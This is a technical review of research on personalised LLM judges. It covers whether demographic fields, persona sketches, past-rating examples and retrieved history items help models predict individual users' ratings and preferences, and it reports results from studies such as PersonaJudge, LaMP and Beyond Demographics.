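Hu and Collier used the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters, to test whether models can use attributes that do predict people's answers. They chose 21 questions that varied in how well a regression could predict the answers from those attributes. The models did better on questions where the regression did better, and one of the best 70-billion-parameter models captured about 81% of the variance that the regression could explain. But where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, as it does in most of the rating datasets, the models' predictions were often almost useless.

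### Demographics and the individual annotator

Those models received no training on the ratings, and training might teach a model how attributes affect judgement. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 people. They trained Llama 3 8B on some of the ratings and tested it on others. Some versions of the model received only the text, and others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary identification number, or both.

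The first test used new texts rated by people who had appeared in training. Adding the four attributes improved predictions in every task, but adding the identification number improved them much more. Using both did about as well as using the number alone. The number is arbitrary, but it lets the model connect a rater with their ratings in the training data, so it works as a kind of preference history.

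The second test used people the model had never seen, so their identification numbers couldn't help. Their attributes made almost no difference, although they should have helped if the model had learned how attributes relate to ratings.

Orlikowski and colleagues explained the contrast by comparing raters who had a unique combination of attributes in the test set, such as the only Black man aged 35 to 39 with a high-school education, with raters who had a common one. The attributes helped mainly with the unique raters, whom they identify just as an ID number would, so the model had mostly learned to recognise individuals by their attributes.

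Claims that demographic conditioning works are hard to interpret when the same people appear in both training and test data, because detailed demographic fields can then improve agreement even if the model has learned nothing about how groups differ. Testing on new people avoids this problem. The study's findings are limited because it relied mainly on one small model and on raters from the United States. It also cites work by Fleisig and colleagues that found the opposite ranking, in which attributes helped and identification numbers did worse than text alone.

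### Stereotyping by attribute

When a judge is given only group membership, it can exaggerate the difference between groups or invent one. In the most recent large test, reported in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave demographic profiles to 23 freely downloadable models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness ratings from Orlikowski and colleagues' collection. They compared the models' predictions with the spread of ratings within each group, so their results describe groups, not individuals.

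Without a profile, the judges' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a profile had almost no effect on average in the 12 models trained to follow instructions, the type developers use as judges. Five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. The profiles moved these judges' ratings slightly closer to those of White people and men, but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but the profiles helped them no more than they helped smaller models.

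Ratings of offensiveness worsened most. The next table shows how much each group's average rating actually differed from the overall average, and how much the group's profile shifted the instruction-trained judges' ratings. Ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.25 is one step on the five-point scale people used.

| Profile | Task | Real difference | Shift in the judges' ratings |
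|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | Offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Woman | Offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | Politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but the profile shifted the judges' ratings about 50% too far. Women rated the comments almost exactly as raters did overall, yet the judges treated them as more easily offended. For Asian raters' politeness ratings, the profile shifted the judges' ratings in the wrong direction.

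Some profiles improved the match for reasons unrelated to the group. The judges underestimated politeness, predicting an average of 0.38 where people gave 0.58, and most profiles happened to raise the judges' ratings. Only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group differed from the average. The other-person control would help reveal this, because a stranger's profile would raise the ratings too.

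Even a correct group average would misrepresent many members. In one example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four women rated a comment about abortion laws. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. No single prediction for "a woman" can match all four. Guessing from group membership is worst for people who are not typical of their group. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested OpenAI models, including GPT-5, on inferring users' preferences from past conversations and found lower accuracy when a preference ran against the stereotype. Models can fall back on stereotypes even when they have better evidence.

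### What people write about themselves

A persona sketch can correct a stereotype, since people can mention what makes them unusual. There is less evidence on sketches than on demographic fields, but one experiment compared the two using the same judge and data. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 to predict choices in a 15% sample of PRISM and added different parts of the participants' survey answers to the prompt. The figures are averages over five runs.

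| Information about the user | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Description of their own values | 63.2% |
| Demographic fields | 63.3% |
| Importance they gave to qualities such as factuality | 63.6% |
| Wishes for how an AI model should behave | 64.2% |

Every addition helped, but by less than two points. Averaging the five runs evens out randomness in the model's output, but the sample of users could still be unusual, so the ranking is uncertain.

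The self-description did no better than the demographic fields. One reason may be that people describe themselves in terms that many others would also choose. An example in the study begins "I value honesty and integrity above all", which gives a judge no reason to prefer either answer to most questions. Wishes for AI behaviour are closer to the judge's task, but they are similarly generic. Another participant wanted the AI to be kind, respectful and truthful, which nearly everyone wants and a judge with no user information would favour anyway. "Keep it short and tell me what you would do" would be more useful, because many people would disagree with it.

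*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) tested ten personas, each defined by a single gender, ethnicity or age, and found that results depend on how the prompt reveals the attribute, for example through an explicit statement in the user's message. A result for one wording may therefore not hold for another, although Hu and Collier found little change when they reordered or paraphrased the attributes in their prompts.

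### When demographic fields are worth using

Demographic fields are easy to collect and are available before a user has rated anything, when there may be no other information about them. But the results for unseen raters in *Beyond Demographics* show that these fields aren't necessarily useful, and research that Occhipinti and colleagues cite found that a person's past ratings or stated values predict their judgements better than demographics do.

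The evidence for using profiles is strongest on political questions. Attributes explained 72% of the variance in presidential votes, and on OpinionQA the full profile raised GPT-4's agreement by about six points. Besides age and sex, the OpinionQA profiles included party and ideology, and the election data covered attitudes and behaviour. A developer who leaves out political affiliation because it is sensitive may lose much of the benefit.

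Predicting someone's opinion is also easier than predicting which answer they want from a chatbot. Tomasz might oppose a 20 mph speed limit and still prefer an answer that presents both sides, as he did in one of his past choices. The survey results don't show how often a person's political views determine which chatbot answer they prefer.

Outside politics, attributes are most likely to help when they relate directly to the content. Orlikowski and colleagues note that differences between raters seem largest in such cases, for example when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. This is a reason to include a few relevant fields rather than every available one. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes supporting evidence from earlier work on survey prediction, in which the three most important attributes did as well as a set that combined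 demographics, ideology and 16 randomly selected attributes. Performance dropped when the prompt contained only age, gender, race and political ideology.

Developers can check whether their demographic fields are worth including before they build a judge. Hu and Collier recommend collecting some ratings along with the raters' attributes, then fitting a regression to predict the ratings from the attributes. If the attributes explain less than about a tenth of the variance in the ratings, adding them to the prompt will probably do little to improve the judge's agreement with the raters.

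## Examples of the user's past ratings in the prompt

A preference history shows what a person chose, so a judge that reads it doesn't have to guess their preferences from their age or religion. The simplest way to use a history is to copy a few items from it into the prompt, each with the person's verdict, and put the new item after them. The model uses these examples to predict the person's verdict on the new item, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning or few-shot prompting.

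### How examples condition a judge

PersonaJudge, the method that He and colleagues developed, builds its prompts in four steps:

1. Split the person's history into a pool of possible examples and a separate set of test items, so that no test item ever appears as an example.
2. Draw one, two, four or eight examples from the pool at random.
3. Write out each example in full, with the conversation, both answers and the person's verdict.
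4. Add the new item in the same format but without a verdict, and ask the model to predict it.

Steps 2 to 4 apply to both rounds of the method. The first round decides between "neutral" and a preference, and the second uses only examples in which the person chose a side. Random sampling is the simplest way to choose examples. Other methods pick the examples most relevant to the new item, or the ones that best predict a separate set of the person's choices.

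PersonaJudge also balances the verdicts. Half the examples in the first round are neutral and half show a preference, and the second round has equal numbers of choices for A and B. This makes the model less likely to repeat whichever verdict is most common in the prompt, but it also hides how often the person gives each verdict. An eight-example prompt in the first round would include four neutral verdicts whether the person calls 80% of pairs neutral or 20%. A one-example prompt can't be balanced this way, so its verdict may bias the prediction. The order of the examples can also affect the prediction, but the procedure doesn't specify an order.

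Examples can reveal a person's criteria, such as Tomasz Wrona's apparent taste for answers that commit to one course of action, and how strictly the person rates. If Tomasz gives 60 out of 100 to answers that most people would give 80, a judge that predicts scores can lower its predictions for him. In pairwise judging, people differ in how large a difference they need before they prefer one answer. If Tomasz calls a pair neutral because both answers give the same advice in different tones, the judge can infer that tone alone doesn't determine his preference.

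A few examples may be too few to show such habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision in writing. A simple classifier correctly identified which annotator had produced a label and explanation 57% of the time from one annotation and 96% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25% by chance. In a single annotation, the topic of the sentences largely obscured the annotator's habits.

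In the same study, adding 50 of an annotator's examples to the prompts of two small models raised agreement with the annotator's labels from 47.2% to 53.5% for Qwen3 4B and from 31.5% to 38.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. In a second task, where annotators rated from −5 to 5 how closely two sentences were related, the examples increased exact matches for both models, but Llama's average error grew from 3.19 to 3.33 points. Part of the improvement may not be specific to the annotator, because anyone's examples would help show a model what the labels mean.

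Training a separate version of each model on hundreds of one annotator's labels and explanations raised agreement on the first task further, to 63.8% and 51.2%. The histories therefore contained more information than these models could use from a prompt, though larger models narrowed the gap.

### The PersonaJudge experiment

He and colleagues tested examples directly on the personalised judge's task, with first-person labels. They recruited 32 professional annotators from an in-house team. The conversations came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which pairs two chatbot answers to the same conversation. Twenty-one annotators compared answers for helpfulness and 21 for harmlessness; ten did both. Each gave 100 verdicts per task, for a total of 4,200. For each annotator and task, the researchers used 40 items as the pool of examples and the other 60 for testing.

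The annotators first read the conversation and chose answer A, answer B or "neutral", while the software recorded what they did on the screen. Later they watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of each answer and why they made their choice.

This produced four types of example: the verdict alone, with the screen recording (interface telemetry), with the spoken reasons, and with both. The researchers combined these with four example counts and four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier) to make 64 configurations. All four models are now old. The unconditioned judge used the same two-round procedure without examples.

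| What the judge received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three verdicts | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and telemetry | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts, spoken reasons and telemetry | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Verdicts and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

(The rows with examples average the four models and the four example counts.)

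Including only past verdicts in the prompt raised agreement by 3.7 points on harmlessness and 0.5 on helpfulness, compared with no examples. Adding spoken reasons increased those gains to 5.3 and 4.1 points, though the improvement over verdicts alone was statistically significant only on helpfulness. The reasons probably help because they show which feature of an answer decided the annotator's choice. Annotators gave these reasons after the fact, so some may be rationalisations, although watching a replay may have helped them remember.

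Adding telemetry to the verdicts made the judge worse, lowering agreement by 3.3 points on harmlessness and 0.9 on helpfulness. It also cancelled much of the benefit of the spoken reasons. The telemetry was a long list of events such as mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and pauses, with screen coordinates and times. These events are weak evidence of why someone preferred an answer, since a long pause could mean careful thought, confusion or a distraction. He and colleagues suggest that summaries, such as how long a person spent on each answer or how often they reread it, might work better. Unlike the spoken reasons, telemetry takes no extra annotation time to collect.

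None of the 64 configurations gave the judge demographic fields or a persona sketch, so the study alone doesn't show that examples work better than sketches. It would also be unfair to compare these gains with the 4.3 points that Dong and colleagues' personas added on PRISM, because the people, answers and models were different and the judge chose between two verdicts instead of three.

### The number of examples and the best configuration

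| Examples | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 50.3% | 51.9% |

Averaged over all models and types of example, a single example was slightly worse than none, and agreement barely changed after four. But this average includes the telemetry, which lowered agreement. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given verdicts and spoken reasons, its agreement on harmlessness rose from 53.2% with two examples to 57.1% with four and 58.1% with eight. The experiment stopped at eight, so it doesn't show whether more examples with reasons would help further. Balepur and colleagues also varied the number of worked examples in their test of researchers' satisfaction, and their judges improved little.

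He and colleagues recommend the configuration with eight examples, spoken reasons and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than the same model without examples. Taken alone, each gain is statistically significant (*p* = 0.046 and 0.008).

But this configuration was the best of 64 tested on the same items, and the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is. After correction for the number of comparisons, only three configurations significantly beat the unconditioned judge on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness. The researchers also drew the examples only once for each annotator and configuration, so a lucky draw could have raised some scores. The gain for new users would probably be smaller than 9.9 points.

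### Examples from the wrong person

As a control, He and colleagues replaced the annotator's own examples in the prompt with someone else's. The judge's agreement with the annotator fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. Agreement was higher with their own examples for 15 of the 21 annotators on harmlessness and 20 of the 21 on helpfulness.

| Examples | Harmlessness, own | Harmlessness, other person's | Helpfulness, own | Helpfulness, other person's |
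|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

He and colleagues report that the advantage is negligible with one example and grows as the judge sees more, which they take as a sign of real personalisation. The harmlessness results fit this pattern. On helpfulness, though, the advantage is already 4.0 points with one example and only 4.2 with eight. One example can hardly describe a person's taste, so something other than personalisation may contribute to the advantage.

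A small part of it could come from an exception made for two of the helpfulness annotators. They almost never chose "neutral", so the judge skipped the first round for them and always picked a side. Predictions made with other people's examples could still be neutral, which would nearly always be wrong for these two.

On helpfulness, other people's examples also did worse than the 49.6% that the judges achieved with none. More than half of the 4.4-point gap therefore seems to come from strangers' examples misleading the judge. The person's own examples improved on no examples by only 1.4 points. On harmlessness, strangers' examples made almost no difference. (These comparisons are approximate because the control reuses predictions made for other annotators, which were available in only 84% of cases.)

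Replacing one user's history with another's can change the topic as well as the person. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, using a model that sorts news articles into 15 categories with the help of six articles from the user's history. They replaced that history with others increasingly similar to it.

| History given to the model | Accuracy | Advantage of the user's own history |
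|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 points |

Most of the ten-point penalty for using a random user's history disappeared when the replacement history covered similar subjects. In another test, on users whose data was not used in training, the user's own history had an advantage of only 0.65 points over a similar user's, too small to distinguish from zero.

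This is a different task from judging, and the criticism applies less to PersonaJudge. He and colleagues assigned conversations to annotators at random from the same collection, so the topics of the examples should not differ systematically between annotators. Topics would differ on a working chatbot because users choose what to ask, so a test there should replace a user's examples with ones of similar content. *Less Is Personal* (2026) includes such a control, replacing a record from the user's history with another person's record of similar content and relevance to the query. *PRIME* (2025) replaced each user's whole profile, along with the model weights trained on that user, with those of more and less similar users, and every measure of performance fell.

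### Who is hard to predict

Average agreement on harmlessness ranged from 37.5% for the least predictable annotator to 56.5% for the most predictable, and on helpfulness from 38.6% to 65.5%. Much of the difference comes from "neutral" verdicts, which people gave for 43.9% of harmlessness pairs and 31.1% of helpfulness pairs, while the unconditioned judges gave them at most 4% of the time. Examples raised the judges' rate to between 10% and 20%, depending on the model and task, which is still far too low. Even with examples, the judges matched only 36% of people's neutral verdicts on harmlessness and 24% on helpfulness.

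On helpfulness, the more often annotators chose "neutral", the less often the judges agreed with them (a correlation of −0.89). On harmlessness the correlation was only −0.27. Annotators who often disagreed with the majority of the others were also harder to predict on both tasks (−0.46 for harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness). Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" on one tended to do so on the other (0.73), but those who were predictable on one were only slightly more likely to be predictable on the other (0.18). Ten people are too few for either figure to be precise.

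The benefit of examples was just as uneven. The unconditioned judges agreed with one harmlessness annotator, number 17 in the published results, only 12% of the time, which suggests that this person called most pairs neutral. With examples, agreement rose to 53%. This annotator accounts for about 2.0 of the 2.8 points by which examples raised average agreement on harmlessness across all configurations, and about 0.9 of the 1.4 points on helpfulness.

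For 11 of the 21 harmlessness annotators, average agreement was lower with examples than without. The judges had already predicted many of these annotators fairly well without examples. The benefit was spread across more annotators when the examples included spoken reasons. Even with annotator 17 left out, agreement was higher with verdicts and reasons than with no examples, by about 3.1 points on harmlessness and 2.6 on helpfulness.

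He et al. looked separately at users' verdicts that differed from the majority verdict on the same item. Judges given examples matched 36.7% of these on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. Random guessing would match a third, so these figures are weak evidence that the judges had learned about the individual user.

When the judge also disagreed with the majority on these items, it chose the annotator's verdict 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice between the two remaining verdicts. This is somewhat better evidence, but a judge could exceed 50% without knowing anything about the annotator. For instance, where the majority prefers A, a dissenter may be more likely to say "neutral" than to prefer B.

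The judges also did not reliably beat a baseline that always predicts each annotator's most frequent verdict. On the full test set, their average was 1.9 points below this baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. Balancing the examples may partly explain this, since it removes information about how often each annotator gives each verdict, which the baseline uses. The recommended configuration scored about 8 points above the baseline's average on harmlessness and 9 points above it on helpfulness, but the researchers report no significance test of that comparison, and it has the same problem that the configuration was the best of 64.

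### Stating the user's average and spread of ratings

When a judge predicts scores, the prompt can state the person's average rating so that the model doesn't have to infer it from examples. The average of *n* randomly chosen ratings typically misses the person's true average by about *σ*/√*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of their ratings. If *σ* is one star, the error is about 0.35 stars with eight examples and 0.1 with a hundred. Stating the average over the whole history is therefore more accurate than having the model infer it from a few examples, and it takes up far less space. Stating it matters even more if the examples are balanced between liked and disliked items, because their average then has almost no relation to the person's overall average.

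*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2026) uses such a prompt for film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset. The prompt states the user's number of ratings, their average, how often they give each score and how their average has changed over time. It then lists the user's highest-rated genres, up to ten films they gave five stars and the last 100 films they rated. A similar description for a dataset of joke ratings includes the median and standard deviation of the user's ratings, and the full text of some of the jokes they liked most and least.

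With the predicted ratings, the researchers needed up to 30% fewer real people for an experiment that compares two items, but this reduction doesn't measure how well the model predicted each person's ratings. They didn't test the prompt without the statistics, so their results don't show whether the statistics help.

For a judge that chooses between two answers, how often a person says "neutral" would be more useful than their average score. One line in the prompt giving that frequency could restore the information that balanced sampling removes, but He and colleagues did not include it. Data from the ten annotators who did both tasks suggest that the habit of saying "neutral" carries over from one kind of judgement to another.

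## Retrieving relevant items from a long history

He and colleagues drew their examples at random from 40 verdicts per person. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could leave thousands of ratings, most of them unrelated to the current question. Retrieval selects a few of these ratings for each new question to use as examples in the prompt.

### Why developers don't paste in the whole history

In *LaMP*, Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) collected reviews by Amazon customers who had each written about 188 other reviews. Each review is roughly 145 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so one customer's history comes to about 27,000 tokens. The model they trained could read 512 tokens. Tomasz Wrona's 60 past choices could easily be as long as one of these customer histories. Current models accept much longer prompts, but a developer still has to pay for the model to process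 the history every time the model gives a verdict.

Irrelevant items can also make the predictions worse. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* found that models answered questions about users more accurately from a few selected turns of past conversation than from the full record. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who likes a lively home full of guests and who asks for help with a moody cat. The preference had nothing to do with the cat, but it still led the model to suggest ideas such as reunions. A judge could make a similar mistake by inferring from Tomasz's choice about the speed limit that he also wants both sides of the argument about his daughter.

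### How LaMP builds a prompt

LaMP is a benchmark for personalised language models. It represents each user *u* by a history *Pu* of past inputs, usually paired with the outputs that the user produced or approved. For a new input *x*, the system builds the prompt in three steps:

1. A query function, *φq*, turns the input into a search query. LaMP simply uses the input itself.
2. A retriever, *ℛ*, searches the history and returns the *k* items that it ranks highest.
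3. A prompt function, *φp*, writes those items into a template and combines them with the new input.

The finished prompt is therefore

*x̄* = *φp*(*x*, *ℛ*(*φq*(*x*), *Pu*, *k*)).

In a personalised judge, the retrieved items would be the user representation *z*. Unlike a persona sketch, *z* now depends on *x*.

The query determines which past items count as similar. If a judge searches with Tomasz's question alone, it will tend to find his past questions about family and education. Adding the two candidate answers to the query might retrieve cases where he chose between a short recommendation and a long list, which is closer to the decision he faces now. LaMP has no task of this kind, so its results don't show which query would work better.

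Retrieving more items leaves less space for each. Salemi and colleagues reserved 256 of the 512 tokens for the new input and divided the rest equally among the retrieved items. With four reviews, each got 64 tokens, less than half the length of an average review. The software shortened the text of long reviews but kept the scores.

They also tried fusion-in-decoder, in which the model reads each item separately alongside the input and combines the results as it writes its output. This made room for 16 items, but it requires extra training and works only with models that have a separate encoder and decoder.

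The benchmark compares four retrievers:

- **Random** picks any item from the user's history.
- **BM25** ranks items by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.
- **Contriever** uses a neural network to convert the query and each item into a list of numbers, then ranks the items by the dot product of the two lists, which tends to be higher for texts with similar meanings.
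- **Recency** returns the newest items, whatever the query.

BM25 would probably miss Tomasz's question "Is 19 too old for an apprenticeship?", because it shares no important words with his question about his daughter. Contriever could find it from its meaning. But neither method checks whether a past choice reveals anything about his taste.

### LaMP's seven tasks

| Task | What the model has to predict | Average items in a new user's history |
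|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | Which of two papers a researcher cited | 91 |
| Movie tagging | Which of 15 tags a user gave a film | 159 |
| Product rating | How many stars a customer gave, from the text of the review | 188 |
| News headlines | The headline a journalist gave an article | 287 |
| Scholarly titles | The title a researcher gave a paper | 90 |
| Email subjects | The subject line a sender wrote | 81 |
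| Tweet paraphrasing | A user's original tweet, from a paraphrase | 18 |

In the last four tasks the model writes text, and the score measures how many words it shares with what the person wrote. Citation identification and product rating are closer to judging, because the model has to predict a choice or a score. These are the results for people who did not appear in the training data, using Flan-T5-base, a small model with 250 million parameters that is now very old:

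| History in the prompt | Citation accuracy | Average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 0.275 |
| One random item from all users | 53.9% | 0.286 |
| One random item of the user's own | 59.8% | 0.284 |
| One item chosen by BM25 | 64.9% | 0.258 |
| One item chosen by Contriever | 68.8% | 0.248 |
| Tuned retriever and number of items | 73.4% | 0.246 |

For citations, using a random item from the researcher's own history instead of one from the general pool added 5.9 points, and using the most similar item from that history added another 9.0. The tuned version also used Contriever, so its further gain of 4.6 points came from showing four items instead of one.

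However, the history in this task consists of the researcher's own papers and contains no earlier choices between references. It mainly indicates the researcher's field, which is why searching by topic helps so much. The wrong option was usually a paper that a co-author had cited, and there is no evidence that the researcher had considered and rejected it.

History helped much less with product ratings because the model could already read the review. A review saying that a kettle leaked on the first day strongly suggests a low rating. History can still show how a customer turns opinions into stars, for example whether "does the job" means three stars or five. The best retrieval method reduced the average error by about a tenth, from 0.275 to 0.246, while a random item from the customer's own history gave slightly worse results than no history. Similarly, history can help a personalised judge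 less when one answer is plainly better.

The gains were smaller on a second version of the benchmark, which tests the later behaviour of people whose earlier data was available for training. Citation accuracy rose from 62.8% to 71.4%, and the rating error fell from 0.280 to 0.266. With only one item in the prompt, the rating error stayed between 0.278 and 0.281 for all four retrievers.

Salemi and colleagues also tested two larger models without extra training. With retrieved items, GPT-3.5's citation accuracy for new users rose from 54.1% to 69.5%. Its average rating error fell from 0.706 to 0.620, but its root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rose from 0.972 to 1.049. The retrieved items seem to have made many of its rating predictions slightly better and some much worse.

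LaMP's results show that retrieval can help a model predict a person's behaviour, but the gains may be larger or smaller when a judge predicts a user's verdict on a chatbot's answers. LaMP does not test that task. None of its users compared two answers, and most of its histories record what people wrote rather than what they preferred to read.

### Does the choice of retriever matter?

Later comparisons found smaller differences between retrievers. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization*, gave Llama 3 70B five items from each user's history. BM25 and Contriever led to citation accuracies of 71.3% and 71.2%, and rating errors of 0.245 and 0.238, respectively. The results are similar partly because both methods chose from the same 20 items, which Contriever had already shortlisted.

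The best method also depends on the task. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) compared the same four retrievers on writing product reviews in a user's style, using a 32-billion-parameter model. Retrieving the most recent reviews worked best, and retrieving random ones worked worst. Recent items may also help a judge if the user's tastes change, but they could all concern a single project the user was working on that week.

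Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024), in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, compared six options for each input in LaMP, including using no history. No option was consistently best. Using no history accounted for 8.5% to 18.4% of the best results, depending on the task and counting ties. They also trained a model to choose among the six. On known users' product ratings, the average error was 0.308 without history, 0.299 with Contriever and 0.264 with the trained chooser. But the chooser needed the output from every option, so the language model had to run six times for each prediction.

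### Similar items or the user's own items

A retrieved item might help because it resembles the new input, or because it comes from the right person. To separate the two effects, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, compared four ways to choose an item for six of the LaMP tasks:

| | Random item | Similar item |
|---|---|---|
| **From other users** | Neither similar nor personal | Similar only |
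| **From the same user** | Personal only | Similar and personal |

Retrieving similar items helped mainly when they came from the user's own history. Similar items from that history gave the best results on nearly every task. Similar items from other users improved results on movie tagging and scholarly titles but worsened them on the other four tasks, and in most tasks they did worse than random items from the user's own history.

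Wu and colleagues then combined inputs from one set of items with outputs from another, so that a paper's abstract might appear with the title of a different paper. For movie tags, headlines and scholarly titles, these mismatches did little harm as long as the outputs came from the user. Showing only the outputs worked about as well as showing complete items, or better. It also left room for more outputs, which raised the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) for movie tagging from 0.571 to 0.626.

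Product rating was the exception. A "4" means little unless the model can see which review it belongs to. Similarly, "chose A" in a judge's examples is meaningless without the two answers. A developer could save space by showing only the user's preferred answers, but the judge then couldn't compare them with the ones the user rejected.

The order of the items had a smaller effect. Putting the most similar item first gave the best results on four of the six tasks. For product ratings, the average error was 0.291 in that order and 0.296 in reverse. Wu and colleagues used only models with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to order.

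### Choosing items by their effect on the prediction

Similarity to the question is only a rough guide to whether an item will help. Yuan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a relaxing film for Friday night. A search for similar text may return an earlier request that also mentions Friday night, even though the person wanted suspense then. An earlier request for something to unwind with would be more useful, though it shares fewer words with the new one.

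A developer can instead measure usefulness directly by adding a past item to the prompt and checking whether the model's prediction improves. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani shortlisted up to 16 items from each user's history, tested each one alone in the prompt, and trained Contriever to rank the helpful ones higher. Citation accuracy for known users rose from 63.6% to 66.8%. To train a judge's retriever this way, the developer would need verdicts that the users had already given, to check which past choices helped the judge predict those verdicts.

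An item may make the correct answer more likely without changing the verdict, so checking only whether the prediction is right gives a coarse signal. Yuan and colleagues therefore used the probability the model assigned to the correct output. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) uses the Bayes factor, a related measure of how far a past turn shifts the model towards the correct response.

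The value of an item also depends on what else is in the prompt. A second example of Tomasz choosing a blunt answer adds less information than the first, and two examples that suggest different preferences may confuse the judge. When Yuan and colleagues changed their system to score each item separately, a small model's citation accuracy fell from 66.2% to 61.3%. But with Llama 3 70B, even the full system improved on Contriever by only one point, from 71.2% to 72.2%.

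### Selecting the smallest sufficient set

Most of these methods retrieve a fixed number of items for every input. *Less Is Personal* presents a method that varies the number. It begins with an empty prompt and a shortlist of up to 20 items from the user's history. At each step, a small model called a controller either adds an item or stops. If it stops at the first step, the language model makes its prediction without any history.

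During training, the method scores possible sets of items on three things:

- **Gain** is how much the set raises the log-probability of the correct output, compared with no history.
- **User-specific gain** is how much more the user's own items help than closely matched items from other people.
- **Cost** is the number of tokens that the set adds to the prompt.

The total score is

gain + *β* × user-specific gain − *λ* × cost,

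with *β* set to 0.4 and *λ* to 0.10 after the three quantities have been put on comparable scales. Suppose that one of Tomasz's past choices about money raises the log-probability of his verdict by 0.05, and that similar choices by other people raise it by 0.03 on average. The user-specific gain from that item is then 0.02.

A set's user-specific gain counts only if the set also does better than no history. Without this rule, a user's items could score well only because other people's items misled the model. Once trained, the controller estimates all three quantities without the correct output or anyone else's data.

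The method had the best results on all six LaMP tasks in the study. With Qwen3.5 9B, a recent model, its citation accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 64.5% for Contriever, and its average rating error was 0.269, compared with 0.314. It also used fewer tokens for the selected items, an average of 510 compared with 931 for Contriever.

Retrieving more history items did not reliably help. When the researchers used a fixed number of items from Contriever, quality was highest with five. Even so, five items gave worse results than no history for 23.2% of inputs, and ten items did so for 31.7%. When the researchers forced the controller to continue after it had decided to stop, one extra item helped in 18.0% of cases and did harm in 16.9%, while three extra items helped in 9.9% and did harm in 35.9%.

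The study's own version of the other-person control suggests that much of the benefit did not depend on the items coming from the user. The user's selected items raised the log-probability of the correct output by 0.041 per token. Matched items from other users raised it by 0.024, nearly 60% as much, and random items from other users raised it by 0.012. Replacing the user's items with the matched items lowered an overall index of quality only from 100 to 99.1.

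This seems to conflict with the finding by Wu and colleagues that similar items from other people often did harm. The difference may come from how closely the items matched. Wu and colleagues searched a random sample of other people's items that was no larger than an average user's history, so even the best match may have been poor. *Less Is Personal* looked for close matches and left out items for which it found none. It also used a much larger model, which may be better at learning from another person's example.

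### Past opinions compared with demographic fields

One early experiment compared retrieved items with demographic fields for the same people. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) used OpinionQA, the collection of Pew survey answers on which Dong and colleagues also tested their judges. The researchers sampled 100 respondents for each of 15 topics, treated a fifth of each person's answers as past opinions, and had GPT-3 predict the rest. They chose relevant opinions by converting the questions and opinions into lists of numbers and comparing them, much as Contriever does.

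| Information about the respondent | Exact answer predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Demographic fields and ideology | 47% |
| 3 most relevant opinions | 51% |
| 8 most relevant opinions | 52% |
| Demographic fields, ideology and up to 16 opinions | 51% |
| Demographic fields, ideology and 8 most relevant opinions | 54% |

Three relevant opinions predicted people's answers better than their demographic fields and ideology combined, and as well as a prompt with those fields and all the available opinions. When the prompt included the fields, using the eight most relevant opinions instead of all of them raised accuracy by three points. The margin of error is about one point, so the three-point gain is reasonable evidence that selection helped. The difference between three and eight opinions on their own could be due to chance.

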